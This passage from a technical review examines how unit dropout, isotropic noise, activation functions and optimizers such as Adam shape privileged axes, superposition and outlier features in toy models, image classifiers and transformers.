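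Specialized groups also appeared in a control that used the extra loss but kept every group active during training, so the competition in that loss seems to have produced the specialization. The masks made each group able to work without the others.

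## Experiments on small models with noise in the hidden layer

The ReLU-output model is a good test of these predictions because rotating its hidden layer leaves the output unchanged when there is no noise, so only the noise in that layer favors particular axes.

Elhage and colleagues trained this model on synthetic features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The probability of being zero is high for sparse features and low for dense ones. The loss is squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

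With five features of unequal importance and two hidden units, a model trained on dense features stores the two most important ones at right angles and does not store the rest. As the features become sparser, the model stores more of them, at first in opposite pairs, where one feature's vector is the negative of the other's. When only one member of a pair is active, the ReLU sets the other's negative output to zero, so the two rarely interfere. When the features are very sparse, the model stores all five, and their vectors form a regular pentagon.

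### Orientation under unit dropout

An informal experiment added unit dropout to the hidden layer and measured which way the features pointed. The features were equally important and far outnumbered the hidden units. After training each model, the experimenter plotted the longest feature weight vector, rescaled to length one. Repeating this for many models with two hidden units gave a set of points on a circle.

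Without dropout, the points spread evenly around the circle, as the rotation symmetry requires. With dropout and sparse features, each active 20% of the time, the points avoided the axes at low drop rates and gathered on them at rates above about 50%. Layers with more units also aligned at high drop rates, which was visible directly in their weights.

The uneven distribution shows that dropout privileges the axes in this model, under the definition based on repeated training runs. It also shows that privileging the axes can lead to alignment or its opposite, depending on the drop rate.

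The linear theory predicts neither result. In the two-feature linear example, dropout favored mixing only because the features had different strengths, and here all the features were equally important. The avoidance at low drop rates is in the direction that the ReLU calculation with fixed weights suggested, but the alignment at high drop rates is in the opposite direction.

If dropout lets features grow longer in some directions than in others, a plot of only the longest vectors will show them clustering in those directions even when the layer as a whole has no preferred orientation. This can happen with a pentagon. However it is rotated, at least one of its five directions lies within 9 degrees of an axis, but its longest feature could still consistently point away from the axes. Two opposite pairs at right angles don't have this problem, because all four features make the same angle with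 the nearest axis.

The effect weakened or disappeared with dense features, which puzzled the experimenter. The linear theory may explain this. If most features are present most of the time, the outputs are usually positive, so the ReLU rarely changes them and the model is nearly linear. In a linear model, the dropout penalty is the same in every orientation if the features are orthogonal and equally strong.

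Someone commenting on the experiment measured the kurtosis of the activation vectors and found that it rose with the drop rate. This supports the plots, but kurtosis is harder to interpret in small layers. The kurtosis of two coordinates about their own mean is always 1, so the measure is uninformative in a two-unit layer. In a five-unit layer, Gaussian coordinates have an average kurtosis of only 2, and a vector with one active unit has a kurtosis of 3.25. The rise in kurtosis is therefore more informative than its level, since even a perfectly aligned layer of this size would barely exceed the usual benchmark of 3.

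### Fewer features, and weaker ones

*Superposition and Dropout*, an independent study of the same model, looked at how many features the layer stores. It used five features in two units and 20 features in five units, with importance falling exponentially across features.

With strong dropout, the two-unit model never formed the pentagon. Even with very sparse features, it stored at most two opposite pairs, and these lay along the units. Strong dropout also reduced superposition in the 20-feature model when its features were sparse, but it made reconstructions worse, and more training did not eliminate the difference. A drop rate of 0.15 gave intermediate results for both superposition and reconstruction.

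Slower training doesn't explain why dropout reduced superposition. The study stopped training a model without dropout once its performance matched that of the dropout model, and the model without dropout still had much more superposition.

Both toy studies also report that dropout usually raises the number of dimensions per feature, which is the number of hidden units divided by the sum of the squared weights. This is weaker evidence than the missing pentagon because, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) points out, multiplying all the weights by a constant changes this measure. Dropout shrinks the weights, at least when training divides the surviving values by $q$. For example, four sparse features stored as two opposite pairs have a squared length of 1 each without dropout and about $q$ with it. At a drop rate of 50%, the measure doubles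 from 0.5 to 1 dimension per feature, although the layer still stores four features in two units.

The exception in *Superposition and Dropout* was dense features of unequal importance, for which dropout slightly increased superposition by giving the less important features weak representations they would otherwise have lacked. This also happened in a linear model. The study's explanation is that dropout makes the model rely more on its output biases, which the noise doesn't affect, and shrinks the weights, so that interference between features does less harm.

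The average activation of the units may also contribute. Dense features are positive on average, so a unit that stores one has a large average value, and dropout noise grows with the square of the activation. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, three quarters of the mean square comes from the average and one quarter from the variation that carries information. Giving an unimportant feature a small weight of the opposite sign lowers the unit's average and so its noise. The benefit is proportional to the small weight and the harm to its square, so some weak superposition should always give a net benefit. If this is right, the weights of weak features should tend to have the opposite sign from that of the unit's main feature, which could be checked in the trained models.

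### Surviving intact or disappearing completely

To explain why dropout reduces superposition, *Superposition and Dropout* proposes that a feature spread over many units is more likely to be disturbed. If a feature uses $n$ units, dropout leaves them all intact with probability $q^n$, which falls as $n$ grows. But the probability that dropout removes them all, $p^n$, also falls.

| Drop rate | One unit: untouched | One unit: lost | Four units: untouched | Four units: all lost |
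|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 15% | 52% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.16% | 41% |

Concentrating each feature on one unit would be best at every drop rate if only undamaged features were useful, and spreading it across units would be best if a feature were useful as long as some of it survived. Neither incentive reverses at 50%, so neither can explain the switch from avoidance to alignment.

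Squared error lies between these extremes, because losing one of four equal units removes a quarter of the feature. Spreading a feature across units also moves most of the noise into directions that may belong to other features, so the outcome depends on how the ReLU and biases affect the errors in those features' outputs.

### Where the 50% threshold could come from

Neither toy study explains the threshold, but a calculation for the arrangement found under strong dropout reproduces it. Suppose two units store four equally important features as two perpendicular pairs of opposite directions, rotated from the axes by an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 45 degrees. Each feature is independently 1 with a small probability $f$ and 0 otherwise.

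When exactly one feature is active and the biases are zero, the best squared length of each feature vector is $q$ and the average error is $p$ at every angle. The ReLU no longer gives 45 degrees the advantage it had in the earlier two-feature calculation, because negative noise on an absent feature's output now appears as positive noise on the opposite feature's output.

Orientation starts to matter at the next order in $f$, where biases and pairs of active features come in. The averaged loss is approximately a constant minus

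$$4f^2\Big[p^2(1-q\sin 2\theta)^2 + pq(\sin 2\theta+\cos 2\theta-1)\Big].$$

The first term comes from the biases and favors alignment. A small positive bias partly replaces the missing output of an active feature whose unit has dropped out. But if the features lie off the axes, losing one unit also pushes an absent feature's output above zero, and the bias increases that error.

The second term comes from the ReLU and favors turning away from the axes. In a slightly turned layer, if a feature from each pair is active and one unit drops out, the output for one of the active features can become negative. The ReLU raises it to zero, which is closer to the correct value of 1.

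For a small turn away from the axes, the bracket changes at the rate $2pq(1-2p)$. This is positive when the drop rate $p$ is below $1/2$, so turning away helps, and negative when $p$ is above $1/2$, so it hurts.

| Drop rate | Best angle from the axes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21 degrees |
| 20% | 19 degrees |
| 30% | 16 degrees |
| 40% | 10 degrees |
| 50% or more | 0 degrees |

The threshold is still 50% if the features' values vary independently instead of always being 1. Both effects of a small turn are then multiplied by the square of the average value, so the balance between them stays the same.

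The agreement with the experiment is encouraging, but the calculation compares only different orientations of one arrangement. At low drop rates, a model with many sparse features may store more than four of them, perhaps as a pentagon. A feature probability of 20% is also not very small. At that probability and a drop rate of 70%, the formula gives a loss about 0.04 lower for alignment than for 45 degrees, out of a total of about 0.5, and training could plausibly respond to a difference of that size. One could test the explanation by fixing the biases at zero, which removes the term that favors alignment. If the explanation is right, the models should then no longer move onto the axes at high drop rates.

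### Dropout in a small classifier

Noise also limits how much a layer can transmit. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) treats a layer as a communication channel and dropout as erasing a fraction $p$ of its units. With suitable error correction, the layer can still reliably transmit a fraction $1-p$ of its original capacity. This error correction requires redundancy among the units.

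Bereska and colleagues tested whether this redundancy increases superposition. They trained small networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on three tasks, each of which required determining whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even. To estimate how many features a layer held, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the layer's activations as a combination of a few components from a larger set. They then counted the components, giving little weight to those that were rarely or weakly active.

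As the drop rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the feature count fell by up to 50%, and accuracy also fell. Narrow networks lost features more sharply than wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant copies use up capacity, so the network discards its less essential features. On this account, dropout can make single units respond to more features while the layer stores fewer in total.

That would reconcile the reduced superposition in the toy models with the tendency toward mixing that the linear theory predicts. It remains an interpretation, because the feature count doesn't depend on how features align with units, so it can't show that the surviving features had become more redundant.

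### Aligned units can still hold several features

Two features that point in opposite directions along one unit's axis count as aligned, but the unit still responds to two unrelated features. Lecomte et al. traced this kind of sharing to chance in the initial weights.

Suppose something in training pushes each feature onto the unit where it started strongest. With $m$ units, two features start on the same unit with probability $1/m$. Half the time they have opposite signs, so the ReLU keeps them from interfering and nothing separates them. For $n$ features, the expected number of shared units is therefore about $n^2/4m$, which is 64 for 256 features and 256 units, and 4 for the same features and 4,096 units.

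Simulations with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 units closely matched this estimate. They pushed features onto single units by penalizing the absolute size of the weights rather than by adding noise, and they never activated two features at once. Two opposite features cancel when both are present, so sharing should decrease in data where features often occur together, though the simulations did not test this.

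Shi and colleagues point out that mixed responses alone are not enough to determine why the mixing occurred. A unit may respond to two features because the model has too few units, or only because of where the features were at the start of training.

### The shape of the noise

The shape of the noise distribution could also push features onto single units. The plus-or-minus noise from before adds $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to each unit. If an absent feature's vector has length one and lies along a unit, the noise in its output is also $\pm\sigma$, and a bias of $-\sigma$ removes it. If the feature is spread equally over four units, the noise in its output is a sum of four terms of $\pm\sigma/2$. One time in 16 this sum reaches $2\sigma$, which exceeds the same bias by $\sigma$, so the average squared error is $\sigma^2/16$.

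When the outputs have negative biases, light-tailed noise tends to favor aligning features with single hidden units, while heavy-tailed noise tends to favor spreading them over several. The relevant property of the noise is its excess kurtosis, which is negative for distributions with lighter tails than a Gaussian. If each unit's noise has excess kurtosis $\kappa$, the noise along a unit vector $u$ has excess kurtosis $\kappa\sum_i u_i^4$. For plus-or-minus noise, this is $-2$ along an axis and $-0.5$ for a feature spread evenly over four units.

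The excess kurtosis of a Bernoulli dropout mask is

$$\frac{1-6pq}{pq}.$$

The excess kurtosis of the Bernoulli dropout mask is $-2$ at a drop rate of 50%, zero at about 21% and 5.1 at 10%. This suggests that features in the toy experiment may avoid the axes at low drop rates because the mask is heavy-tailed, and align with them at high rates because it is light-tailed.

The conjecture is untested and fits the reported threshold poorly, since it would put the change near 21% instead of 50%. The kurtosis formula is also symmetric in $p$ and $q$, so the mask becomes heavy-tailed again above 79%, where the conjecture would predict a return to avoidance. Another difference from added noise is that dropout leaves inactive units unchanged. The explanation based on biases and active pairs gives the right threshold without these difficulties. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by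 comparing masks with the same variance but different kurtosis.

### Isotropic noise in a layer that already has axes

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) added isotropic Gaussian noise to images and trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer to reconstruct the clean versions. The hidden units became specialized even though the noise had no preferred axes. In the main experiments, the layer had 10,000 units and the images came from CIFAR-10.

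More noise made the units more selective. Fewer of them responded to any given image, and many learned to detect edges at particular positions and angles, much like cells in the visual system. Most units stayed sparse after training gradually removed the noise.

The mechanism depends on the ReLU. A unit whose input stays well below zero outputs zero and so blocks the noise. An active unit passes the noise on, so a unit should stay off most of the time and respond strongly when it turns on. Two units with similar incoming weights also receive correlated noise, which favors giving them different features.

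This result is consistent with the rule that isotropic noise privileges no basis. The ReLU had already privileged the basis of individual units, and the noise changed how the network used those units. In a linear hidden layer, the same input noise would leave every rotation equally good.

ReLU and two similar one-sided activation functions generally produced sparse units, while sigmoid and tanh did not. All of these functions privilege the axes, so a privileged basis alone is not enough for noise to make units specialize. The function must also have a state in which the unit is off and insensitive to small changes.

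Bricken and colleagues also added the noise deeper in a three-layer network, just before the second or third layer. During training, the preceding weights and biases grew very large, making the activations much larger than the noise. The matched isotropic control is meant to rule out this way of avoiding the noise.

### Comparisons that are still missing

The experiments on the ReLU-output model show that unit dropout can privilege the axes, but not how much of the effect is specific to Bernoulli masks. No toy study seems to have compared unit dropout with Gaussian dropout, DropConnect, group masks and matched isotropic noise in the same model.

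Gaussian dropout would be the most informative addition. For two opposite pairs with one feature active at value 1, noise strength $s = 1$, no biases and the weights fixed at their noiseless values, the average squared errors are:

| Noise | Aligned | 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli dropout | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian dropout | 0.83 | 0.95 |

As before, the ReLU limits the error when Gaussian noise would make the active feature's output negative, and this correction is larger when a single unit represents the feature. Gaussian dropout should therefore favor alignment here even without biases, though the advantage shrinks quickly with weaker noise, to less than 0.01 at $s = 0.25$. The earlier result for two features without opposite partners was the reverse, so anyone comparing the two schemes has to check which arrangement the model has learned.

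DropConnect on the encoding weights should also behave differently from unit dropout. The two are identical when only one feature is active, but with several, DropConnect masks each feature's contribution separately. Under the same calculation for opposite pairs with small $f$, DropConnect favors alignment at every drop rate, with no avoidance below 50%.

With matched isotropic noise, or with one mask shared by both units, the features should again spread evenly around the circle. If they still gathered on the axes in either case, something else in the training, such as the optimizer, would have to be the cause.

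## Image networks trained with, without and with rotated dropout

Unlike the small models, networks that classify photographs usually apply a ReLU to the layers people inspect. Comparing such networks trained with and without dropout can show whether dropout changes how well units match concepts, but it is harder to tell whether the axes of the noise caused the change.

### Matching units to concepts

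When Bau and colleagues rotated the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the number of visual concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Their labeled images cover 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, textures and colors.

For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the image and marked the region above that level. They then took the region labeled as, say, "lamp", and divided the area where the two regions overlap by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if this ratio, computed over the whole collection, is above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each pass it with an overlap of 77 pixels, but changing it did not change how the networks ranked. They assigned each unit only its best-matching concept,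 and a layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people found interpretable, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested whether a network can learn as well from rotated values as from the original ones. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet that recognized 365 kinds of scene with 50.3% accuracy, then retrained its fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original values and to 51.7% with randomly rotated ones.

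Godfrey and colleagues found a significant loss of accuracy in a similar test, but they rotated the values just before a ReLU. Here the rotation came after the ReLU and the pooling, and the linear map that followed could absorb it. Two networks can therefore be almost equally accurate even if one has many more concept-matching units than the other.

### Removing dropout from the fully connected layers

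Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet on 205 kinds of scene, four times with the usual dropout in its fully connected layers and once without dropout. Accuracy was about 50.0% with dropout and 49.2% without it. In the last convolutional layer, the network without dropout had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

The four networks with dropout started from different random weights but ended with similar numbers of detectors, so the starting weights probably don't explain the whole difference between them and the network without dropout. The size of that difference is uncertain because only one network was trained without dropout, and the paper shows the counts for each kind of concept only as bars, without numbers.

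The dropout masks acted on the fully connected layers, but the measured units were in the convolutional layer before them. The weights of the first fully connected layer can undo any rotation of its input before a mask acts, so this dropout privileges no axes among the convolutional units. The measurements therefore don't show that dropout's axes turn units into object detectors. The ReLU and the pooling do privilege axes among the convolutional units, because both treat each channel separately.

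Dropout in later layers can still change which features the convolutional layer learns. But by this measure, a texture detector can be as well aligned with its unit as an object detector, so replacing one with the other changes what the units represent without changing how well they align. A better test of alignment would have been to rotate the network trained without dropout and see whether its count fell by a similar fraction, but the paper doesn't report this.

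When Zhou and colleagues later put channel dropout on the last convolutional layer itself, far fewer of its units matched a concept. They also removed units one at a time and measured the drop in accuracy on the class most affected. In the ordinary network, this drop exceeded 10 percentage points for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer. Removing a bed detector, for example, lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points but overall accuracy by only 0.2. Removing random directions did less damage to particular classes than removing units did. With dropout on the last convolutional layer, removing a single unit from that layer did less damage, but removing one from the layer below, which had no dropout, did more.

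Together, the two experiments suggest that dropout spreads information across the units it masks and makes the units one layer earlier more specialized. This reading is tentative, because both experiments used AlexNet and they measured specialization in different ways. Still, it suggests that anyone asking whether dropout makes units interpretable should first check which layer the dropout acts on.

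### Dropout along rotated axes

A more direct way to separate the effects of the mask from those of the ReLU is to rotate the mask. Rahmani and Atia choose an orthonormal matrix $G$ with columns $g_i$, express the activation vector in terms of those columns, and keep a random subset of the components:

$$\tilde h = \sum_i m_i\,(g_i^\top h)\,g_i, \qquad m_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q).$$

They leave the surviving components unscaled during training and rescale the values at test time. If $G$ is the identity matrix, this is ordinary unit dropout. They also tried a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign, so every column involves all the units equally. Finally, they tried a random basis, which they redrew after each epoch (one pass through the training data).

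For example, with four units, $h = (1,0,0,0)$, $s = 1$ and the survivors rescaled as before, unit dropout puts noise of variance 1 on the first unit and none on the others, while Hadamard dropout adds noise of variance $1/4$ in every direction. If $h$ is instead $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, a column of the Hadamard matrix, unit dropout adds noise of equal variance in every direction, and Hadamard dropout puts all of its noise along $h$.

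The linear theory still applies with the columns of $G$ in place of the units, but its prediction about alignment can reverse. In the earlier two-unit example, unit dropout gave the aligned layer a penalty of $10s$ and the layer at 45 degrees a penalty of $8s$. The axes of a two-unit Hadamard mask are at 45 degrees to the units, so that mask gives the aligned layer a penalty of $8s$ and the layer at 45 degrees a penalty of $10s$.

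The same holds in wider layers of this kind. When each feature has its own unit, every feature is spread evenly over the Hadamard columns, so the columns have equal shares of the penalty however strong the features are. This alignment gives the lowest possible penalty, though other orientations may do equally well. Masking the Hadamard columns instead of the units could therefore make features more likely to align with the units.

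Rahmani and Atia compared the three bases on handwritten digits. They used only 20,000 training images for a fully connected network with three layers and 15,000 for a convolutional network with five, to make overfitting worse. Both networks trained for 50 epochs without dropout and then for 200 with it, at a drop rate of 0.2 on the input and 0.5 in later layers. In the convolutional layers, the masks acted along rotated channel axes. The best gains over training without dropout were:

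| Network | Hadamard basis | Random basis | Unit axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2.38 | 2.14 | 2.03 |
| Convolutional | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

The paper doesn't give a unit for these gains, but they accompany curves of test error, so they are presumably percentage points. If so, the advantage over the unit axes is 35 of the 10,000 test images for the Hadamard basis in the fully connected network, and 18 for the random basis in the convolutional network. The ranking of the bases is uncertain because each gain is the best that a run achieved, the paper reports no repeated runs, and a different basis came first in each network.

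It is much clearer that dropout still improved accuracy when its axes were not the units. The random basis is especially good evidence because it changed 200 times during training, so the noise did not consistently favor any direction. RotationOut, whose noise has a covariance without preferred axes, also improved accuracy.

Rahmani and Atia measured only test error, so neither experiment shows what happened to the features, and nobody seems to have examined the units of a network trained this way. A ReLU came before each mask in the hidden layers, so the features could have stayed on the units, moved toward the columns of $G$ or ended up somewhere in between. The first 50 epochs, which had no dropout, may also have fixed much of the features' orientation.

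Repeating the Hadamard experiment with dropout from the start would be useful, followed by measuring how well the activations align with the unit axes and with the columns of $G$. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* describes a suitable measurement, which sweeps a cone through the plane of two chosen axes and records the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. A peak at the unit axes or at the columns of $G$ would show which axes the activations favor. The published experiments with this method left out regularization so that only the activation function could cause alignment.

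*Regularization of Deep Neural Networks with Spectral Dropout* (2017) also applies dropout along axes other than the units, by discarding spectral components of a layer's output. Unlike ordinary dropout, it discards components treated as noise rather than choosing them at random, and it does so during testing as well as training. The change of axes would therefore be only one possible reason for any difference in performance between the two methods.

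### Bernoulli and Gaussian dropout in trained classifiers

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, used both Bernoulli and Gaussian dropout while studying how classifiers come to separate categories. For each layer, they drew 1,000 pairs of images from the same category and 1,000 pairs from different categories. They measured how far apart the two activation vectors in a pair were with the cosine distance,

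$$D = 1 - \frac{f_1\cdot f_2}{\|f_1\|\,\|f_2\|}.$$

Their "categoricality index" is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of distances. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if every same-category pair is closer together than every different-category pair.

On handwritten digits, the index rose with depth even without dropout, and it rose slightly more steeply with either Gaussian or Bernoulli noise. The Gaussian noise was in a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, where the noise strength $s$ was 0.11, 0.25 and 0.67 in successive hidden layers. The Bernoulli noise was in a convolutional network, where $s$ was 0.25 after each convolutional block and 1 after the fully connected layer. Each network had its own control without noise. Both kinds of dropout are therefore compatible with well-separated categories, but the experiment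 can't show which one separates them better, because the networks and noise strengths differed.

Even a direct comparison with this index could not show which axes the noise made special. A rotation preserves lengths and dot products, so it leaves every cosine distance, and therefore the index, unchanged. Suppose images of cats give the activation vector $(1,0)$ and images of dogs give $(0,1)$. Each unit then responds to one animal, and the distance between the categories is 1. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the vectors are $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The second unit now responds identically to cats and dogs, but the distance is still 1.

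Measurements of single units can also underestimate how much information a population contains. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal describe recordings from a visual area in monkeys' brains where an index computed neuron by neuron showed less information about categories than a later analysis of the whole population found. Similarly, if dropout lowers the scores of single units, the layer may still separate the categories just as well.

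### Newer measurements of single units

Few studies have both varied dropout and used a measure that depends on the units. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) does both, using Fourier coefficients to identify sets of neurons that jointly influence a network's output. In a hidden layer of a digit classifier, these sets looked much less distributed with fairly strong dropout than without it.

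This seems to contradict the AlexNet result, in which dropout spread information about each class over many units. Both results may hold if the sets represent joint effects, which depend on several neurons at once. At a drop rate of 50%, an effect that needs five neurons survives the mask only about 3% of the time, so relying on it does little to reduce the training loss. If five neurons each carry a copy of the same feature, any copy that survives is useful by itself. Dropout could therefore reduce joint effects while spreading each feature over more units.

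Another approach is to check whether separately trained networks arrive at the same axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares networks unit by unit and reports that convolutional image networks trained from different starting weights tend to converge on similar but not identical axes.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit in one language model to the most correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation of the matched pairs on new inputs. Randomly rotating the units lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, a small drop that occurred in all 12 pairs of models. They took the method from Khosla and colleagues, who had found the same pattern in networks for vision and hearing.

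This test would suit a comparison of dropout schemes because it doesn't require features to lie along the units. If two networks mix the same features in the same way, their units match even though each unit responds to several features. A drop in the correlation after rotation would therefore be evidence of a privileged basis, even if the features aren't aligned with it. No drop would be harder to interpret, because the linear theory allows many equally good orientations in a wide layer, and two networks could end up with different ones.

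One could isolate the effect of the noise by training pairs of networks from different starting weights under each scheme and comparing how much rotation lowers the match between the two networks in a layer without a ReLU. Training without noise would be an essential control, because *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?* (Robinson and Bonner, 2025) found specialized units even in layers with no activation function at their output. The degree of specialization depended on the training method, but the study did not vary the noise.

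## Other causes of special axes, and how to tell them from dropout

If the units of a network trained with dropout match meaningful concepts, and rotating the layer destroys the match, that doesn't show that dropout made the units meaningful. Activation functions, normalization layers and optimizers can also single out units, often along the same axes as unit dropout.

One-to-one connections between units may not come from training. After training, Bird rotates the layers so that each unit feeds exactly one unit of the next layer. This leaves the network's output unchanged as long as its activation functions treat all directions alike. Someone who received only the rotated network could easily attribute these connections to training.

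### Outlier coordinates in a transformer

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through one weight matrix and adds its result back through another. Rotating the stream and adjusting those matrices to match leaves the output unchanged, so no single coordinate of the stream should be special. But Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate.

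Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. On a test batch of 131,072 tokens, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once. The activations' kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was far above 3, but randomly rotating the activations lowered it to almost exactly 3.

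They first suspected LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean, rescales the vector, and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. Those separate scales make it depend on the axes. They replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has one learned scale for the whole vector, so it didn't depend on the axes. The model performed just as well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

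Rounding seems an unlikely cause of special axes. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favor keeping large and small features in separate coordinates, but rotating the finished model changed its test loss of about 3.02 by much less than changing the random seed did.

They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one, all the layers used the same rotation, so they shared a basis that differed from the stream's. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models performed about as well as the original, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. With the shared rotation, however, the heavy tails reappeared in the layers' basis. With independent rotations, only slight tails remained, mostly in early layers.

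The outliers come from the computation inside the layers and become large only when many layers use the same basis. The network can perform well whichever basis they appear in. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed them to the optimizer, Adam, as the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes. They did not vary dropout, so their experiments don't show whether it contributes.

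### How far Adam is to blame

Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of its square. It then changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a small constant. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about $\eta$, however large the gradient is. For two weights with gradient $(1,0)$, the step has length $\eta$. After a rotation of 45 degrees the gradient is $(0.71,0.71)$, so both weights move by $\eta$ and the step has length $1.41\eta$.

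The rotations that commute with this first step are the signed permutations. If the gradient lies along one axis, the rotated step must have entries of $0$ or $\pm\eta$ and length $\eta$, so it also lies along one axis. Unit dropout allows the same rotations, so knowing which axes of the residual stream are special can't tell us whether Adam or dropout made them special.

Changing the optimizer is more informative. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters and measured the kurtosis of the stream:

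| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (no averaging of the gradient itself) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Plain gradient descent | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The two gradient-descent runs were eight times longer than the others, which makes them hard to compare with Adam. OrthoAdam is the better comparison because it computes Adam's averages in randomly rotated coordinates, so it keeps Adam's speed without favoring the coordinates in which the network stores its weights.

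He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found much the same with SOAP, an optimizer that runs a variant of Adam in rotated coordinates derived from the gradients. SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 in a standard model with 125 million parameters. (They compute kurtosis from each unit's root-mean-square activation, so its minimum is 1.) Adam again produced more outliers than gradient descent on an image classifier, even though the two train it at similar speeds.

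Adam can't be the only cause, though. The models in the table also used a modified softmax and a normalization layer with a single scale. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 323 when the softmax was ordinary and 381 when the normalization layer had a separate scale for each coordinate. In longer runs of the GPT-2-style model, switching only the optimizer to OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis of tokens after the first from about 141 to 20, but left the first token's at 446. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam had almost no effect without the modified softmax.

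The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that Muon, an optimizer without Adam's preference for particular axes, doesn't eliminate the outliers by itself. Combining Muon with single-scale normalization and one further change did eliminate them in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

He and colleagues partly dispute the conclusion that normalization doesn't cause special axes. Elhage and colleagues had changed the kind of normalization, whereas He and colleagues removed the standard normalization layers altogether and made other changes to keep training stable. Kurtosis fell from 25.6 to 3.6 even with Adam. The two results are compatible. A normalization layer with one scale has no axes of its own, so it can't determine which coordinates become special, but it may still encourage large values in coordinates that something else has made special.

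*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outliers are useful because a network can use them to control the size of its other coordinates. A very large value in one coordinate makes the normalization layer shrink all the others. In the models studied, the learned scales for outlier coordinates were tiny, for example 0.006 against an average of 1, so the outliers contributed little after normalization. In a model with 2 billion parameters, capping activations at 100 made training diverge. Adding an explicit gate to do the rescaling lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss.

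By contrast, *S2D* (2026) calls the size of the outliers a preventable artifact of Adam's preference for particular axes. The two explanations are partly about different things. Rescaling explains why a large component is useful, but with a single scale it would be equally useful in any direction. With separate scales, putting it on an axis has an advantage, because one small scale can then remove it after normalization. That would explain why outliers returned under OrthoAdam with separate scales. It doesn't explain why they returned with an ordinary softmax, which, like a single scale, has no preferred coordinates in the stream.

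Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers worse after a random rotation of the parameter space, which seems to contradict the finding that rotations are harmless. But they also found structured rotations that preserve or even improve Adam's performance. Rotating only the residual stream is a structured rotation, since it never mixes weights from different matrices. Adam may well benefit from some of the axes it uses without benefiting from those of the residual stream.

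### Removing dropout made the outliers larger

He and colleagues also trained the 125-million-parameter model with and without dropout, in three architectures, keeping Adam's other settings fixed. Their kurtosis measure, averaged over layers, was:

| Architecture | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.6 | 46.7 |
| Gated attention | 4.5 | 28.8 |
| No standard normalization layers | 3.6 | 7.1 |

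Dropout therefore doesn't seem to cause these outliers, and probably restrains them. This fits the linear theory, in which a unit adds a lot to the dropout penalty if it is strongly active and later layers rely on it.

The use of outliers for rescaling suggests a more specific reason. If a stream has 768 coordinates with values of about 1, and one layer adds a value of 100 to a single coordinate, the root-mean-square of the vector rises to about 3.7. If dropout removes that value, the root-mean-square falls back to about 1, and every other coordinate is 3.7 times larger after normalization than it would be without dropout. If the layer instead adds a vector of the same length spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, dropping a tenth of them changes the root-mean-square by only about 5%. Dropout on the layer's output should therefore discourage a network from relying on one coordinate for rescaling.

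He and colleagues switched off all dropout at once, so their comparison can't show which placement mattered. Removing dropout also improved perplexity by about half a point in each architecture, so the networks trained with and without it differed in how well they had learned the task, as well as in noise.

### Moving the activation function's axes

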